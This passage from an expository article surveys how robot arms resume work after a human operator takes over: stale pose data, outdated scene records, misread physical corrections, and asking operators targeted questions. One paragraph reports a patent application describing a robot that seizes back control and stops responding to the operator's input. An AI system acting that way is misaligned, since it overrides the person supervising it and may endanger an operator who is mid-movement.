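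Holding the current pose requires an up-to-date measurement of it. The simulated arm lunged because its controller had adopted an out-of-date measurement as its target. The forum post proposes that the simulator wait until the measured joint angles match the starting pose before turning the controller on, or that the controller set its target at its first update after activation, when new measurements should have arrived. The first fix doesn't transfer directly to a handback, because the operator decides where the arm ends up, so there is no known pose to wait for.

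Holding the current pose can also remove a force that the task needs. An impedance controller pushes in proportion to the distance between the set-point and the arm, so it presses a peg into a hole by using a set-point slightly beyond the hole. If the software resets the set-point to the measured pose, the push drops to zero. An arm that uses the same offset to support a heavy object would sag.

Software can also check the start state before it executes a stored plan. MoveIt, a widely used open-source program for planning arm motions, compares the first point of a trajectory with the arm's measured joint angles and rejects the trajectory if they differ by more than a set tolerance. In the constructed example, this check would catch the 12 cm gap if the software applied it to the rest of the plan. A rejection is usually much better than a sweep, but the robot then needs a new plan or more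 human help.

When the arm is in the right place, the check can pass a plan that is wrong for another reason. For example, if the operator sets the cup in its slot by hand and returns the gripper to the rim, the trajectory passes, and the arm goes on to place a cup it no longer holds. Relative moves can go unchecked because they contain no starting position to compare with the arm's. The software would have to store the pose at which the policy predicted them and compare that instead.

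### Replanning

Replanning from the state in which the operator left the robot removes both the jump and the displaced replay. Ai and colleagues do this on both their mobile robot and the single arm. The arm must wait for the new prediction, but if the policy takes 100 milliseconds per prediction, the pause is short compared with most corrections.

Replanning more often doesn't ensure that a robot replans at the right moment. Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four of their policies executed between queries. At all 18 settings, success remained 11.1 to 23.0 points lower when the scene changed than when it didn't. One policy, X-VLA, completed only 10.8% of the changed cases when it queried after every two actions, and 39.2% when it queried after every sixteen. Its chunk length changed with the query interval, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interval. Still, the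 result gives designers a reason to force one new prediction at the handback without shortening the interval for the rest of the task.

A new plan can also carry over part of the old intention if its inputs are out of date. Such inputs include the rest of an old action chunk, frozen predictions, an observation from before the takeover, and a goal the operator has already achieved.

The policies that Ai and colleagues ran on their mobile robot each receive one instruction for the whole task, such as fetching a bowl, putting bread in it and placing it on the counter, and must estimate their progress from camera images. Because they have no step counter to go out of date, they avoid repeating a stored step, but the next action depends on whether the policy recognises the operator's work as a finished step.

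## Acting on a scene the operator has changed

At a handback, a robot can discard every old command, measure where its arm is, compute a new plan and still do the wrong thing, because the planner works from a scene model. If nothing updated that model while the operator had control, the new plan will not account for what the operator changed.

### What goes out of date

Suppose an arm is packing six cups from a table into the six slots of a crate. It has filled slots 1 to 3 and jams while lowering cup 4. The operator takes over, pulls the cup out of the gripper by hand and puts it in slot 4. She sees that cup 2 is cracked, so she takes it out and leaves it on the table. Along the way she bumps cups 5 and 6, which slide 5 cm, and she puts down a roll of tape between them and the crate. Then she hands control back. If the software tracked none of this, each change causes a different error:

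| What the operator did | What the scene model still lists | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Took cup 4 out of the gripper | Cup 4 in the gripper | Carries an empty gripper to the crate |
| Put cup 4 in slot 4 | Slot 4 empty | Repeats the step and presses its gripper onto the cup |
| Took cup 2 out of slot 2 | Slot 2 full | Skips slot 2 and leaves the crate a cup short |
| Bumped cups 5 and 6 | Their old positions | Closes its gripper on air |
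| Left a roll of tape on the table | A clear path | Hits the tape |

One error can lead to the next if a program counts a step as done once it has sent the commands. The program will close the gripper on nothing, move it empty to slot 5, open it and record the slot as full. Learned policies do something similar even without an operator. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a policy that missed its grasp on a bowl and carried the empty gripper towards the plate anyway.

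A wrong entry for the gripper also affects collision checking, because motion planners commonly treat a held object as part of the arm. If the record lists a cup that the gripper isn't holding, the arm takes needless detours. It is more dangerous for the record to list the gripper as empty when the operator has left a long tool in it, because the planner will steer the fingers, but not the tool, clear of the crate.

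### 3T and the first answer

Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, who worked on robots for NASA's Johnson Space Center, described this problem in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997). A robot resuming work doesn't know how the person has changed its surroundings or which parts of the task are complete, which can make resuming dangerous. Their extreme example was a person who forgets to secure a fastener that the robot's plan relies on. They expected subtler side effects, such as a tool left at a slightly different angle, to be more common.

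They built their solution on 3T, robot control software with three layers. A planner sets out the steps of a task, a sequencer breaks each step into actions, and a set of skills carries them out. The skills layer has separate programs for acting and for detecting events, such as a gripper closing on an object. When a person takes over, the acting programs stop but the detection programs keep running, so the software can mark steps complete as the person finishes them. Sometimes the usual sensor can't detect a step because a person does it differently from the robot. For example, if a person throws a manual switch instead of the electrical one the robot would use, a camera can monitor the manual switch.

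When the operator hands back control, the software rechecks only what the operator's actions are likely to have changed. In a simulated space station, an operator had to grasp a light with the robot's left arm but mistakenly commanded the right arm, which picked up a fire extinguisher. The software kept waiting for a left-arm grasp until the operator corrected the error. It then also checked the right arm, recorded that it was holding the extinguisher, and could later put the extinguisher away on command.

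This worked because the designers had foreseen that the wrong arm might grasp something and written that extra look into the step. Kortenkamp and colleagues acknowledged that they had to work out in advance which steps could leave the record wrong. They hoped a planner would eventually generate recovery plans, but they had not yet applied 3T's planning layer to traded control. They also wanted the person to be able to correct the software about changes its sensors cannot detect. The paper describes early implementations and gives no measurements.

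A robot that keeps watching while a person operates it can also surprise the operator by taking back control. *Autonomous Robot with On Demand Teleoperation* (Menon, Sun and Brantner, 2019), a patent application from the robotics company Dexterity, describes a robot that monitors progress during teleoperation and looks for a way to do the next task itself. In some versions, once it finds one, it takes back control on its own and stops responding to the operator's input. The robot's record of the scene might be current, but the operator could be in the middle of a movement. The application describes a possible design and isn't evidence that any robot works this way.

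### Sliding autonomy at Carnegie Mellon

In sliding autonomy, people and software can swap control of parts of a task while it is running. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) applied it to three robots building a square frame from four beams and four connecting nodes. A crane braced each node, a mobile arm inserted the beams, and a camera robot supplied positions.

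Nearly every task had an action part and a monitoring part, and either a person or the software could do each one. When the operator used the crane to brace a node, the camera robot kept watching, and once it detected that the crane was in place, the arm approached with the beam. The software sometimes couldn't tell whether a beam was in, because the gap between beam and node was about as small as the error in the camera's measurements, though a person watching the video often could.

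The monitors mostly checked whether the current task was complete, so the operator could complete it in any way. But Sellner and colleagues reported that the team lost coordination if the operator did extra tasks first, undid earlier work or changed the plan. In the crate example, a monitor of this kind would detect cup 4 in its slot but not the removal of cup 2.

Two members of the project each ran 48 trials, and the robots ran 24 more on their own. Adding one beam took 437 to 492 seconds on average in the modes with some autonomy, compared with 729 to 911 seconds in full teleoperation. The robots succeeded in 75% of trials on their own and 96% under teleoperation, and success generally rose with human involvement. These rates cover the whole system, not the handbacks in particular. The operators had helped build the system, so they were probably less likely than strangers to do something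 its monitors would miss.

### The 2012 executive and its preconditions

In *Failure Recovery with Shared Autonomy*, Sankaran, Pitzer and Osentoski (2012) built a program for the PR2 personal robot that runs a task as a series of steps (a task executive). They added a recovery state, called the oracle, that the program can enter from any step and leave for any other.

When a step fails, the oracle chooses a response based on a running estimate of how often that step has failed recently. If the step rarely fails, the software tries to meet its preconditions, the conditions it needs to work, and then retries it. If the software can't meet them, it goes back to the most recent step that has none. If the step fails moderately often, the software makes one such attempt before calling a person, and if it fails often, the software calls a person at once. The person can steer the arm or mark the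 object in a camera image, and then choose the step from which the robot continues, which directly corrects the robot's place in the task.

In 150 trials of moving an object on a table, the robot's software recovered by itself in 39 and called a person in 6. In 100 trials of fetching a drink from a refrigerator, it recovered by itself in 46 and called a person in 9. Sankaran and colleagues report that human intervention fell from 26% to 4% in the first experiment and from 46% to 9% in the second. They got the higher figures by assuming that every trial the software rescued would otherwise have needed a person, rather than by measuring them in a separate run. If the rescued trials don't include those that did need a person, the starting rates would be 30% and 55%. The results don't show how often the robot went wrong after a person had helped.

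The preconditions for a grasp include an empty gripper, which is the right thing to check after a handback. However, the software checked preconditions only after an action had failed, because in normal running the robot's earlier steps would already have satisfied them. That reasoning no longer holds after a handback, because a person has done some of those steps. Some wrong actions also don't register as failures, so a check that waits for a failure can miss them. For example, an arm that opens its empty gripper over slot 5 has carried out its commands correctly. Software that already stores preconditions could check them at every handback, before the first movement.

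### Three ways to correct the record

The most thorough remedy is to sense everything again. The robot moves its arm out of the cameras' view, photographs the whole workspace, locates every object, replaces its record and then plans. In the crate example it would find the tape, the shifted cups, the empty gripper, the full slot 4 and the empty slot 2. But images don't show why the operator moved things, so the robot could find the cracked cup on the table and put it back in an empty slot. Images also can't show what is inside a closed box or whether a fastener is tight. Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted to avoid constant general scans because they use so many resources, but one scan per handback is a small burden for most arms.

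A less demanding remedy is to check the preconditions of the next step. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a planner that does this by asking a vision model about camera images. Before picking up a cup, it checks that the cup is on the table, that the arm can reach it and that the hand is empty. If an answer contradicts the record, the planner corrects the record and plans again. After the action, it checks for the intended effect, for instance that the robot now holds the cup.

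In the crate example, the next step in the old plan is to place cup 4, which requires cup 4 to be in the gripper. That check fails, so the software looks for the cup, finds it in slot 4 and moves on to cup 5. It checks cup 5's position and finds the 5 cm shift. It detects the tape only if a clear path is one of the preconditions. It doesn't detect the undone work in slot 2, because filling slot 5 doesn't depend on it. Checking the next step misses undone work unless a later step relies on that work, so the robot also needs to check the whole crate at the end.

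The software can instead ask the operator. She would probably report placing cup 4 and removing a cracked cup, and only she can supply the second fact. She would be less likely to mention the bump, which she may not have noticed, or the tape, which she may not have thought mattered. Asking also takes her time, and a person who forgot to secure a fastener may report that it is secure. Kortenkamp and colleagues suggested showing people the robot's records and using the success conditions of the planned steps to choose the questions. A specific question such as "Is slot 4 full?" is easier to answer accurately than "What did you do?"

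For the crate, the robot could sensibly look over the whole table once, ask one question about anything the operator removed or rejected, and check each later step's preconditions before starting it.

After a robot corrects one fact, conclusions that depend on it may still be wrong. *REMM* (Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a permanent log of events separate from a list of facts that current evidence supports, and by linking each completed step to the fact that justified it. If the cameras show cup 2 outside the crate, the software withdraws the entry "cup 2 packed", leaves the entries for cups 1 and 3 unchanged and schedules a repair. It accepts a visual change only if two separate observations agree with a confidence of at least 0.8. Failing to detect an object is never enough to withdraw a fact, because the object may be out of sight. A separate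 rule covers outcomes that an operator confirms.

In trials where something disrupted a transport task, the robot's average recorded progress was 91% with this memory and 57% with the strongest alternative. The evidence is thin, since there were only 51 trials, including some with operator assistance, across three kinds of task. Without the operator's explanation, this memory might also schedule the return of the cracked cup.

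### Policies that see only the current image

A learned policy that acts on current camera images has no scene model to go out of date. Its images would show the shifted cups and the full slot 4, and it could adjust to both if its training had covered such scenes. But scenes from different stages of a task can look the same.

In *AGM* (2026), a robot must pick up and place a cube five times. Before each repetition, the camera shows one cube, one empty target and an approaching gripper, so the image doesn't show how many repetitions are complete. A policy without a record of its progress scored zero on these tasks. *IntentVLA* (2026) measured this kind of ambiguity in a benchmark built to contain it. Among the states whose images were most similar, an average of 49.7% required a different next move. The share in ordinary tasks is probably lower.

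Such policies both repeat and skip steps. A policy in *RoboMemArena* (2026) repeatedly opened the same drawer when it was supposed to search several. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy picked up a radio and put it down without pressing its button, and in a parcel task it could skip the barcode scan. These mistakes are easier to make after a handback. If an operator scans a parcel and puts it back where it was, the policy receives the same image as if nobody had scanned it.

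Adding memory gives the policy a record again, but that record can be wrong. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a policy whose memory holds 32 timestamped frames spaced evenly over the run so far. In simulation, the robot had to move a cube a set number of times and then press a button. When they made the robot hold still twice for five seconds, success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 runs, and on a second counting task from 44 to 10. In nearly every failure, the robot pressed the button too early. The policy had learned from steadily paced demonstrations, in which elapsed time is a good guide to progress, so it treated time spent waiting as progress on the task.

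When Zhang and An kept the pause frames out of the memory, success returned to within three runs of the original level. Removing the time stamps did not fix the problem, because the pause frames still took up space in the memory. Training on runs with added pauses made the policy worse at counting. Organising the memory by events instead of time recovered at least half of the lost success without retraining.

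They name an operator's pause as one ordinary cause of such waiting. So this policy could skip a step even if the operator only stops the robot, thinks for five seconds and lets it go. Software that freezes a policy without clearing its memory should also keep the frozen period out of that memory.

Memory works better when it records outcomes. In a *NativeMEM* (2026) test, a person adds an item after the robot has scanned the others, and the robot has to scan only the new one. In one run, the robot failed to grasp an item, tried again and finished the scan. A policy that counted attempts would have moved on after the failed grasp. In a *PRTS* test, a person moved one gear back to its starting place after the robot had finished an assembly. The robot had to redo only that part, and it recovered consistently in about five such trials per task.

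### Pausing, verifying and going back

Some recent methods add a check between an interruption and the next movement. *PATCH* checks whether something has entered the arm's path. It uses the current action chunk to work out which strip of the camera image the arm is about to cross. It then predicts how that strip should look as the arm moves, and holds the arm still if an unexplained change persists there. Changes elsewhere in the image don't stop the robot.

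Its tests compared three monitors under 20 disturbances each, with the same software handling the pause and restart. One was modelled on a failure detector called FIPER, and another passed the camera images to a large vision-language model.

| Monitor | Correctly signalled the obstruction | Correctly resumed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PATCH* | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| FIPER-style | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
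| Vision-language model | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The monitors were about equally good at detecting a problem, but differed in whether they could detect that it was over, which a handback requires. In the runs shown, a second robot cleared the obstruction, and the software calls a person only when no robot can help. The monitor would probably stop the arm in front of the tape, but would not react to the empty slot 2 unless the arm was about to cross it.

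Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, go back to an earlier point instead of continuing from the current one. Their software detects trouble by comparing each new action chunk with the plan from one step earlier:

$$\text{TIDE}_t = \frac{1}{TD}\sum_{\tau,d}\left(\hat{A}_{t-1,\tau,d} - \tilde{A}_{t,\tau,d}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{A}_{t-1}$ is the earlier plan, $\tilde{A}_t$ is the new chunk, $T$ is the number of future steps that both cover, and $D$ is the number of values in each action. A large result means the policy has abruptly changed its plan. The threshold is based on ten successful runs. When the result exceeds it, the arm returns to a checkpoint, a pose from a good moment in the task, such as just after a completed grasp. The software then clears the old plan and the policy starts again.

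The tests covered six two-armed tasks, with 20 runs of each. To disturb a run, a person nudged objects or reopened drawers until part of the task visibly failed, then stopped. With disturbance, average success was 18.3% for the policy alone and 76.7% with the rewind. Without disturbance, the rewind raised it from 66.7% to 80.0%. The point the arm returned to mattered most. When the arm retreated only until the warning signal cleared, success under disturbance was 20.8%, hardly better than with no recovery.

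The software chooses the checkpoint by comparing the current view with stored ones, so if a person reopens a drawer, an earlier checkpoint can become the best match. But the rewind moves only the arm, so returning to the pose just after a grasp doesn't put the cup back in the gripper. Zheng and colleagues leave scene checks before recovery to future work.

*Reasoning on Call* (2026) includes such a check, although an AI agent intervenes instead of a person. When the agent takes over a step, it keeps control until it has verified the outcome. The software then adds the verified result to its memory and confirms the next step before the policy resumes with a new prediction. A human operator could likewise confirm the outcome before returning control.

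The arm also needs a clear path back to a checkpoint. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, nothing was in the way, so the arm went straight there. For cluttered workspaces, they suggest using a motion planner or replaying the recent movements backwards, since the arm has just travelled that route safely. That reasoning fails after an operator's turn, because the roll of tape may now be lying on the route.

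## Misreading the operator's corrections to a robot arm

A robot can measure its own pose, locate every object on the table and still do something the operator didn't want, because those measurements don't include her reason for stepping in. Suppose an arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk, and the operator pushes it down a few centimetres. If she wants the mug to pass under a lamp, the push applies only to that moment. If she thinks the mug would break if it fell from that height, the push applies to the rest of the trip and perhaps to every later trip. Or she may have bumped the arm while reaching for a pen.

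If the software treats a lasting preference as a one-off, the arm rises again when the operator lets go, and she has to keep pushing it down. If it treats a one-off as a lasting preference, the push changes how the arm moves for the rest of the task, and the change may appear long afterward, in a place where she never touched the arm.

Impedance control, the most common way of handling pushes, is designed to let the arm give way like a spring and then return to its planned path, so a correction has no lasting effect. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, and that the robot should therefore change its objective as well as its position.

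### Turning a push into new weights

Their software scores each possible path by a few features, such as the mug's height, its tilt or its distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight, and the arm follows the path with the best weighted total. The person knows the right weights, but the robot has only an estimate, $\hat\theta$, and plans the path $\xi_R$ that is best under that estimate.

When somebody pushes the arm, the software first constructs the path that the person presumably wanted, $\xi_H$. It shifts the current point of the planned path in the direction of the push and bends the stretches on either side to join up with it, leaving the two ends fixed. It then adds up the features along each path, written $\Phi$, and changes the weights by the difference:

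$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^{t} + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\right)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move. The software immediately plans a new path with the new weights, so the rest of the motion can change even after the person lets go.

The plus sign is there because these weights define a reward, which the robot maximises. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, write the same rule for a cost, which the robot minimises, so the sign is reversed:

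$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right)$$

In a constructed example, a robot has a cost weight of 0.5 for height above the desk and 0.5 for closeness to a laptop. A person pushes the arm down to lower the mug. Pushing a jointed arm in exactly one direction is difficult, and it also slides slightly towards the laptop. The push changes the height feature by −0.10 and the closeness feature by +0.05. With a step size of 4, the new weights are:

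$$\text{height: } 0.5 - 4(-0.10) = 0.9 \qquad \text{laptop: } 0.5 - 4(0.05) = 0.3$$

The robot now keeps the mug lower, as she wanted, but it also guards the laptop less, which nobody asked for. (With the plus sign, the weights would have become 0.1 and 0.7, and the robot would have cared less about height after a downward push.)

The side effect may not show until later. Suppose the arm then has to choose between a low path over the laptop, with a height of 0.2 and a closeness of 0.6, and a path round the laptop that has to clear a stack of books, with a height of 0.35 and a closeness of 0.3. The costs are:

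| Weights | Cost of going over the laptop | Cost of going round it | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.400 | 0.325 | Round |
| After updating both (0.9 and 0.3) | 0.360 | 0.405 | Over |
| After updating height only (0.9 and 0.5) | 0.480 | 0.465 | Round |

The person pushed the mug down, and the robot later carried coffee over her laptop. A display of the learned weights could have warned her.

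### What happened when people pushed the arm

Bajcsy and colleagues compared learning with ordinary impedance control in a study of ten people, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup in three tasks. It started each one with a wrong objective, so it ignored the cup's tilt, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Participants did each task twice with each kind of control. When the robot learned, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each).

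Participants' ratings suggest that learning made the robot less work to correct but no more predictable. On seven-point scales, where higher was better, they rated how well the robot understood what they wanted at 5.10 with learning and 1.70 without, and how little effort it took at 5.10 and 1.25. The learning robot was no easier to anticipate, at 4.70 against 4.90, and ratings of how surprising its responses were did not differ significantly either. One participant reported that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

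The conditions also made the pushes easier to interpret than in ordinary use. Only one weight could change in each task, so the software could not attribute a push to the wrong feature. The researchers also showed participants the desired path beforehand, so there was no doubt about what they wanted. The study covered learning within a single task, and Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should carry a learned preference over to the next one. The software therefore treated each push as applying to the rest of the trip and did not try to distinguish a one-time correction from a lasting preference.

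*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes software that always replans the robot arm's path from the start of the task to the goal, although replanning from the arm's current position would take less computation. If the planned path always passed through the current position, the arm would never resist a push, and the person couldn't feel where it was heading or whether it needed another push. In a handback after teleoperation, by contrast, replanning from the current pose prevents a jump, and the remote operator may not be able to feel the arm's resistance anyway.

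### Updating one feature at a time

In 2018 the same group proposed a rule that changes only one weight at each moment of contact, the one for the feature that the push changed most. In the laptop example, the push changed height by 0.10 and closeness by 0.05, so only the height weight changes and the weights end up at 0.9 and 0.5. The person can still correct another feature with a later push.

The rule treats the largest change as the intended one. If the arm had slipped further sideways than down, changing height by −0.05 and closeness by +0.10, the rule would have lowered the laptop weight to 0.1 and left the height weight at 0.5. Updating both weights would at least have raised the height weight to 0.7.

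Losey and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident. That person corrected the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules did equally well.

They also ran a study with twelve people, in which the robot could adjust its weights for the cup's height and tilt. Updating one weight at a time produced fewer changes in the wrong direction than updating both, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. When both weights started out wrong, it also finished with more accurate weights. When only the height weight was wrong, it kept the tilt weight closer to ideal but learned the height weight less accurately, possibly because it ignored the height information in any push that tilted the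 cup more than it lowered it. The two rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed.

Both rules also treat each push as separate evidence, but an operator may need several pushes to show what she wants. She might lift the arm clear of a crate, move it sideways and lower it, and the lift alone would suggest that she wanted the arm higher. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that such corrections are connected and that a robot loses information by interpreting them separately.

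### Corrections the robot has no feature for

A robot can't choose the right feature if it doesn't have it. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who pushes an arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm closer to the table. The standard rule therefore raises the weight on staying near the table, and the arm moves lower for the rest of the task.

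Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change in features. Somebody who wanted the arm lower would push it down. If she pushed mostly sideways and the arm dropped only a little, she probably wanted something else. The software calculates the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $u_H^*$, and compares it with the actual push, $u_H$:

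$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can act. The real system works with torques at the arm's joints, but this example uses forces in three dimensions for simplicity. If she pushes down with 2 newtons and sideways with 1, the gentlest push that lowers the arm as much is 2 newtons straight down, so $\hat\beta = 3/(2 \times 1) = 1.5$. If she pushes down with 2 newtons and sideways with 10, the gentlest push is the same, but $\hat\beta = 3/(2 \times 100) = 0.015$. The second push is probably not meant to correct the arm's height.

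The software uses $\hat\beta$ to estimate the probability that the push concerned a feature already in its model. The estimate is based on pushes that the researchers had collected from twelve people who were told what to correct. The weights change by the full amount if the probability is near one and hardly change if it is near zero.

In another study, twelve people corrected an arm that either had or lacked the feature they were asked to adjust. When the robot lacked the feature, the cautious rule produced motion significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001). When the robot had it, the two rules performed alike. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious rule, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task or at understanding what they wanted. A robot that learns less from a push it can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing, but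 it still doesn't know what the person wanted, so it may drift back towards her when she lets go, and she will have to push again.

The check fails when an unknown feature varies with a known one. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked twelve people to guide an arm through a whole movement while keeping a cup away from their bodies. Some of the paths also stayed far from a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the body, and it inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took a short path past the laptop, and from one of those the robot correctly inferred that no known feature explained the movement. More examples help only if some of them avoid one object without avoiding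 the other.

People can also express a known feature in an unexpected way. Asked to keep the cup near the table, most participants lowered it gradually. By the robot's measure, the best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt at an unclear goal. The twelve demonstrations together indicated the right feature.

A robot may also have a feature that doesn't work in its current surroundings. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) warns that if a robot's learned sense of distance to objects did not generalise to a new arrangement, the robot would attribute the person's correction to a wrong feature, just as it would if it had no distance feature. Researchers have also built robots that ask the person to teach the missing feature through movements. This takes more of the person's time, but it supplies the feature,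 whereas the cautious rule only limits the damage.

### Corrections as training data

Learned policies usually have no list of weights to adjust. Instead, the software records the camera images and the operator's actions during a takeover, and engineers retrain the policy to act similarly in similar situations. Ai and colleagues found that corrections can be better training data than complete demonstrations.

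*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI coding agent that first practises a task in a virtual copy of the workstation and develops recovery skills from its failures. The agent then runs four real robot stations, checks whether recoveries have worked and asks for human help when needed. The recordings go back into training, and over successive rounds success rose and human intervention fell. *Recova* trains separate policies on recordings of the task and recordings of recoveries. This should also reduce one kind of misreading, because the robot is less likely to make a move in normal work that only makes sense after a jam.

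How engineers use the recordings matters, as well as how many they have. *EgoRecovery* (2026) started with 50 successful robot runs and 20 robot recoveries, and the resulting policy recovered in 28 of 80 trials. Adding 600 recoveries demonstrated by people raised this to 50 of 80 when the researchers mixed them into the data, and to 60 of 80 with their own method. The people were deliberately demonstrating recovery, not taking over during a task, so the purpose of each recording was clear from the start.

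During a real takeover, an operator's correction often includes motions that the robot shouldn't always repeat. An operator who frees a jammed arm may swing it wide to avoid her own coffee cup, and the recording doesn't include her reason. If the cup is out of the camera's view, a policy trained on the recording could learn to swing wide every time. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) makes the more general point that a correction may be only an acceptable recovery, better than what the robot was doing but not what the person would ideally want. Training a policy to copy the correction treats it as ideal.

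The decision to take over is also ambiguous, because people sometimes step in when the robot would have succeeded and sometimes leave it to fail. MILE, an earlier method that Wang adapted for comparison, assumes that people intervene when the behaviour they prefer seems sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do. An operator who wrongly expects the arm to hit something may therefore interrupt a good approach. If the training software labels the moments before each takeover as mistakes, the robot learns to avoid a good movement. A robot that is hard to predict could therefore collect misleading data about its own behaviour.

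Wang's method makes a weaker assumption, because it doesn't require the correction to be the best possible movement. It uses 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised an arm picking up and placing objects. The method trains a small neural network to score the robot's behaviour from pairs in which one item is presumably better. Some pairs compare the corrected movement with the movement it replaced. Others compare successive moments before the takeover, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse in the person's view.

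The two kinds of pair were useful for different things. To test whether the scores reflected what people wanted, Wang used them to infer where on the table the object was supposed to go. Comparing the corrected and replaced movements moment by moment gave an average error of 0.073, where zero is perfect, while comparing them only as wholes gave 0.703. The moments before the takeover were better for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds, against 1.18 seconds for the moment-by-moment comparison of corrections. Shuffling the order of the scores made these predictions worse, so the build-up to a takeover helped predict it. Using both kinds of pair together worked well on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

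This suggests that software should store the seconds before a takeover along with the correction, and treat why the operator stepped in as a separate question from where she wanted the arm. Wang did not use the scores to control a robot, so it is unknown whether they would reduce repeat corrections.

### Corrections in words

A spoken or typed correction can show whether the operator wants a change once or every time, which a push alone doesn't. "Just this once" and "always keep it lower" could accompany the same movement of the arm. Words can also name the feature the operator wants to change. If a person says "lower" while pushing down, the software can ignore the sideways slip. Under the one-feature rule, the software could only guess from the size of the change that the slip was unintended.

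But words are often vague about the movement. "Lower" doesn't specify a distance, "left" could mean the operator's left or the robot's, and "no, not there" rules out one place without indicating another. A push supplies the missing direction and distance, so words and a push together leave less to guess than either alone.

The timing of a spoken correction can also make it ambiguous. If the operator says "not that one" just as the arm moves from one cup to the next, the software has to work out which cup she meant. She may have meant the cup the arm was dealing with when she started speaking, or the one just before it, since she needed time to react. If the robot confirmed the instruction in specific terms, such as "I'll leave the blue cup", she could catch a mistake before the arm moved.

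The 2024 paper *Yell at your robot* reported that language corrections can improve a robot's work on the fly. But even a clear reply may be wrong, as when a remote operator mistakenly answered "No" to a robotaxi in Austin. When the reply is to an open question such as "What should I do?", the software must still work out which of its many internal decisions to change.

### Asking about the part that is unsure

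A robot built from separate modules can ask a narrower question. *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* (Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm that does this while picking up food for people who can't feed themselves. One module names a food on the plate, another finds it in the camera image, another chooses whether to skewer, scoop or twirl it, and the last decides where to put the fork.

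The robot asks a different question for each module. It asks the person to say the name of a food on the plate, tap two corners of a box around it on a tablet, say which skill to use, or tap two points on the tablet to guide the fork. The answer replaces that module's output, so the software doesn't have to infer from a push or a general complaint which of its four decisions was wrong. If the person says "scoop", for example, the skill becomes scooping.

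The robot must still choose the right question. Banerjee and colleagues give each module a confidence score, checked against examples with known answers, and estimate how much work each question would be for the person. The software uses both to choose which module to ask about, and acts without asking when the likely gain is too small to justify the person's effort.

They tested this in a laboratory with ten people who wore resistance bands to imitate limited mobility. The robot tried to pick up five pieces of food from each plate, with up to three attempts at each. Participants found the system significantly less mentally and physically demanding than a robot that asked all four questions every time, and rated it more successful than one that never asked. Two people with severe mobility limitations, one with multiple sclerosis and one paralysed by a spinal cord injury, also tried the system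 at home and were more satisfied with it than with either alternative. One of them said voice control would be easier than touching the tablet.

In a second laboratory study with ten other people, the researchers made the food-naming module give a wrong name nine times in ten. They compared their method with a robot that asked about the module with the lowest confidence score. Their method picked up food more successfully and with less work for participants. The choice of module to ask about matters because an early mistake affects later steps. If the first module names a food that isn't on the plate, the second looks for something that isn't there, and even a careful answer to a question about the fork won't correct the name.

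These studies measured successful bites, workload and satisfaction, not how often the robot misread an answer, so they are only indirect evidence for asking narrow questions. Narrow questions also require separate modules. A single learned policy that goes straight from camera images to movement counts as one module in this scheme, so the robot can't ask which part of it is unsure.

People can misunderstand even a narrow question from a robot. Asked "Could you tell me a food item that is on the plate?", somebody might think they only need to identify a food and name the most obvious one. The robot then goes to pick up that food for their next bite. "Which food would you like next?" would make the consequence clear.

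The software also stores the answers about food names and skills with the images they referred to, and reuses an answer when a new image looks similar enough, so the person does not have to answer the same question repeatedly. This reuse creates the same ambiguity as the push on the mug, because "scoop" may have been right for one crumbling piece of chicken and wrong for the firm piece beside it. The robot could ask whether the answer applies to this piece or to all similar ones, but the person would then have one more question to answer.

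## Robotaxis that resume on remote advice

Robotaxis also send people narrow questions when their software has low confidence. The person who answers works in an office, often in another state or country, and sees the street only through the vehicle's sensors. The same person may be helping a different vehicle a few seconds later.

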